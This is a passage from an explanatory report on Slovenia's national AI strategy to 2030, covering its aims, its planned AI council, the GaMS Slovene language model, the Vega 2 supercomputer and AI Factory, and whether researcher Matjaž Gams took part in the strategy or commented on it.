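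The strategy has five aims, including sovereign capacity, wider use, defence and international standing. It leaves the measures, deadlines, sources of money and indicators of success to later action plans, because officials want more flexible planning for a technology that changes quickly. As a result, nobody can yet hold the government to specific figures, as the consultants could with the 86 indicators of the 2021 programme. Officials list failure to carry out the strategy among the threats. They also plan an AI council to advise the government, monitor progress and give civil society a voice, alongside a coordinating group led by the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

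Gams does not appear in the strategy's second appendix, which covers how officials prepared the document. This is weaker evidence that he was not involved than his absence from the 2021 list, because the appendix names institutions but no individual contributors. In August 2025 the ministry invited all research and academic institutions to take part, and in December it held two meetings with AI experts. He could have contributed through either, but there is no evidence that he did. He did have access to the officials responsible. On 8 October 2025, about six weeks before the ministry published the draft, he chaired the opening of a session at which Mojca Štruc, the head of the government's Digital Society Directorate, gave the address, according to Information Society 2025's *Slovenian Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

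The strategy refers several times to GaMS, a large language model for Slovene that a consortium led by the University of Ljubljana's computing faculty began developing in 2024. The Government of Slovenia's *Fourth national conference on artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the model's full name as "Generative Model for Slovenian". The name is unrelated to Matjaž Gams.

### Computers and capital

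In June 2025 the government presented GaMS as one of the country's three largest AI projects. The others were a new supercomputer, Vega 2, and the Slovenian AI Factory, which will give companies, researchers and public bodies access to computing power, ready-trained models and data. A consortium had won European money for the factory and the supercomputer in March 2025. Gams's employer, the Jožef Stefan Institute, coordinated the bid, though no document shows that he had a part in the investment. Vega 2 will stand in a data centre in Maribor, where builders laid the foundation stone in May 2025.

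European funds make this possible for a small country, but relying on them limits Slovenia's claim to "sovereignty". Officials say the United States is directing hundreds of billions into models and data centres, while China is building a self-sufficient system from chips to applications. Slovenia cannot match either on its own. Its private capital is growing from a very low base. Venture investment in its AI start-ups rose from an average of 5 million dollars a year between 2017 and 2021 to 40 million in 2023.

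A search found no comment by Gams on the supercomputer, the AI Factory or the 2030 strategy, and no statement by him on AI policy from 2026. The recent parliamentary items on his page at the Jožef Stefan Institute are about demography and farming. The closest thing to a verdict on state spending is in the 2024 foreword he signed with Ciglarič, which reports that the conference gave that year's "information lemon" prize to a ministry's purchase and distribution of personal computers.

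The government expected to adopt the strategy on 22 January 2026. A time stamp in one of the document's reference links corresponds to 2 February, so officials were probably still editing the text after the planned adoption date. Public discussion has since turned to putting AI into practice. In her report on a forum held on 7 May, the President of Slovenia (2026) wrote that AI was already in use, often without guidance or an understanding of what happens in the background. The Government of Slovenia's *Fifth national conference on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a June conference where the main topic was also the shift from potential to practice. Neither event shows whether the government that followed Robert Golob's in 2026 has kept the strategy or set up the AI council.
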